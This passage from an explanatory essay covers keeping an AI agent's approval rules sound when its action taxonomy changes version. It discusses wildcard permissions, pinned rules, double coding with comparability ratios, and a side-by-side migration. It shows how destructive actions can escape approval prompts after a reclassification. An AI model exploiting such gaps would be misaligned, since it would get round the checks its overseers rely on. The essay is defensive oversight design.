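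Pinned rules also need upkeep. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (1979) introduced procedures so that the office could compile and update inventories of incorporated materials. The company needs a similar inventory of its pinned rules, with a review date for each.

Pinning works only as long as somebody can still apply the old version. Elastic's users can leave an existing rule mapped to an earlier version of ATT&CK, but when they create or edit a rule, they can choose only version 19. Each extra version in use also adds work. If a company has rules pinned to three versions, its labeller may have to classify every call three times.

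An older clause in the *Normative References* of DICOM, a medical imaging standard, names particular editions of other standards but encourages the parties to an agreement to look into using newer ones. Oversight rules would benefit from a firmer version of this compromise, in which each rule stays tied to one version of the taxonomy and someone must review the rule within a fixed time of each new release. What the rule covers could still change, because tools and labelling habits can change while the definitions stay the same.

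### Permissions that widen by themselves

Many cloud systems have rules that follow the latest list of actions without mentioning a version. In Amazon's cloud service, AWS, an administrator can give a program permission for `s3:*`, where the asterisk is a wildcard that covers every action in the storage service S3. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* also gives the example `iam:*AccessKey*`, which covers every action in the access-management service whose name contains "AccessKey". That includes both listing access keys, which only reads information, and deleting them.

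A wildcard in a permission is in effect a category defined by names. When Amazon adds an action whose name matches the wildcard, every program with that permission can use the action immediately. Tenable's *5.1.3 Minimize wildcard use in Roles and ClusterRoles* warns that wildcards in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, may give inadvertent access to kinds of resource added later. A permission for everything except a list of named actions has the same problem, because a new action won't be on the list.

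Administrators use wildcards anyway because one asterisk can replace hundreds of named actions, and listing them all is tedious. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the rule does:

| How the rule names actions | Rule that lets the agent act | Rule that makes the agent ask |
|---|---|---|
| One by one | A new action stays off limits until somebody adds it | A new action escapes the rule |
| By wildcard | The agent can use a new action at once | The agent must ask about a new action at once |

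So the company should name the actions it allows one by one and use broad patterns for those it restricts. "Ask before `drive:delete*`" is too narrow because it would miss `sync_folders`. "Ask before `drive:*`" would cover it but also require approval for every harmless read, so the company can then list the reads that may run without a prompt.

Similarly, a rule that allows something should stay pinned to its taxonomy version until somebody reviews it, but a rule that requires approval for destructive actions can safely cover any action that either version classes as destructive. In the invented log, this would keep the 15 prompts about access and add prompts for the deletions by `sync_folders`, though the company may later decide it doesn't need some of them.

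### Comparing counts across versions

After a new version is introduced, old and new figures are also no longer directly comparable. In the example, the number of actions classed as destructive falls from 40 to 25 although the agent did nothing differently. Health statisticians deal with this problem by classifying the same cases under both versions, which is called double coding.

In 1999 the United States began to record causes of death under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, ICD-10. It had about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in ICD-9. To measure the effect of the change, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and compared these with ICD-10 codes for the same deaths. They calculated a comparability ratio for each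 cause:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new version / deaths assigned to it under the old version

The number of deaths attributed to septicaemia (blood poisoning) rose from 17,791 to 21,258, a ratio of 1.1949. For viral hepatitis it fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.8343. The ratio for heart disease was 0.9858, a small relative change that amounts to 8,841 deaths.

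Wisconsin counted 376 deaths from septicaemia in 1999. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* multiplies the 1998 count by the ratio and gets 379, so there was no real change. The unadjusted 1998 count must have been about 318, which would have made septicaemia deaths appear to rise by 18% in a year.

Some of the differences came from the instructions to coders, not from the categories. Under ICD-10, coders treat cardiac arrest as an ill-defined condition and generally ignore it if the death certificate names a better-defined cause. This accounts for most of the fall in deaths coded as heart disease. Coders also treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than before, so they choose it less often as the underlying cause. A company that double codes its log should apply each version with its own labelling instructions, or it will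 measure only part of the change.

Difficult cases tend to be missing from such studies. The coding programs rejected about 20% of the 1996 certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand when Anderson and colleagues published their preliminary results. The rejected certificates included rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery. Anderson and colleagues thought serious bias was unlikely in the ratios they published, and they left out causes for which they had too little data. The difficult calls in an agent's log may matter most, so the company should label them by hand before it relies on the result.

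In the invented log, the ratio for destructive actions is 25/40, or 0.625. Suppose the company recorded 500 destructive actions in the last month of version 1 and 400 in the first month of version 2. If behaviour had not changed, the company would have recorded only about 500 × 0.625 = 313 under version 2, so destructive actions have risen by about 28%, even though the recorded count fell by 20%. The ratio is based on only 40 cases, so it could plausibly be anywhere between 0.47 and 0.76. Even at 0.76, the expected count would be 380, so destructive actions have probably increased.

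The ratio can't replace the share of changed outcomes, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. If version 2 moved 15 actions out of "destructive" and 15 others in, the ratio would be 1, but 30 actions would get a different response. A ratio from one group of cases also may not suit another. The US health agency CDC warns that the national ratios may not be appropriate for particular ages, races or sexes. Similarly, a ratio from the accounts department's agents may be misleading for agents that write software.

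### Moving to a new version

A company adopting version 2 should start with a crosswalk from each old category to its successors, naming the version on both sides. A reused identifier then causes no confusion, because `ACT-04` in version 1 and `ACT-04` in version 2 are separate entries. The kind of change also matters, because a program can suggest a replacement only if there is one. In ATT&CK's release notes, a "revoked" entry has a replacement, a "deprecated" one has none, and a "deleted" one is no longer in the data. Somebody has to decide what to do about deprecated and deleted entries.

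Software can find the affected rules. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes an editor for people who have linked their security controls to ATT&CK. When the user chooses the new version, the editor flags every link to a changed entry and shows whether the identifier, name, description or recommended defences differ. The user then reviews each link and marks it as done. The company could build the same check for its oversight rules, as long as it compares definitions as well as identifiers.

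Next, the company replays old cases under both versions and calculates the share whose outcomes differ. This works only if the log includes the facts of each call as well as its old label.

The replay shows which rules a split affects, and a person then decides what each rule should cover. The rule's author is the best person to ask, because rules that use the same category can have different purposes. The author of "ask before any destructive action" probably wants to keep the prompts about access, but a rule to e-mail the client after any destructive action may have been meant only for deleted client files. If nobody has decided by the release date, both new categories should keep the old response. If two categories with different responses are merged, the stricter response is the safer default.

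The company should then run both versions side by side for a while. Each new call gets a label from both, and the stricter response applies. When the agent tries to remove the bookkeeper's access, and nobody has yet written a rule for access changes, the log might record:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | `ACT-04`, destructive | `ACT-12`, access change |
| Response under the rules | Ask | Run |
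| What happened | The agent asked | The agent asked |

Somebody reviews every call on which the responses differ. This period can reveal problems that the replay missed, because it includes new tools and shows how people react to the new prompts. It also doubles the labelling work, so the company will want to keep it short, but a month may be too short for rare actions. If a kind of call occurs once a month on average, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in one month and a 5% chance of seeing none in three.

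Once version 2 takes over, every log entry should record the category, the response, and the versions of the vocabulary, the rule and the labeller. If the company relabels old entries, it should keep the old label alongside the new one, because the old label is needed to explain why the agent did or didn't ask at the time. It should also keep the definitions of retired categories, because those categories sometimes return. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20 of ATT&CK brought back a technique for attacking mobile devices that had last appeared in version 11.
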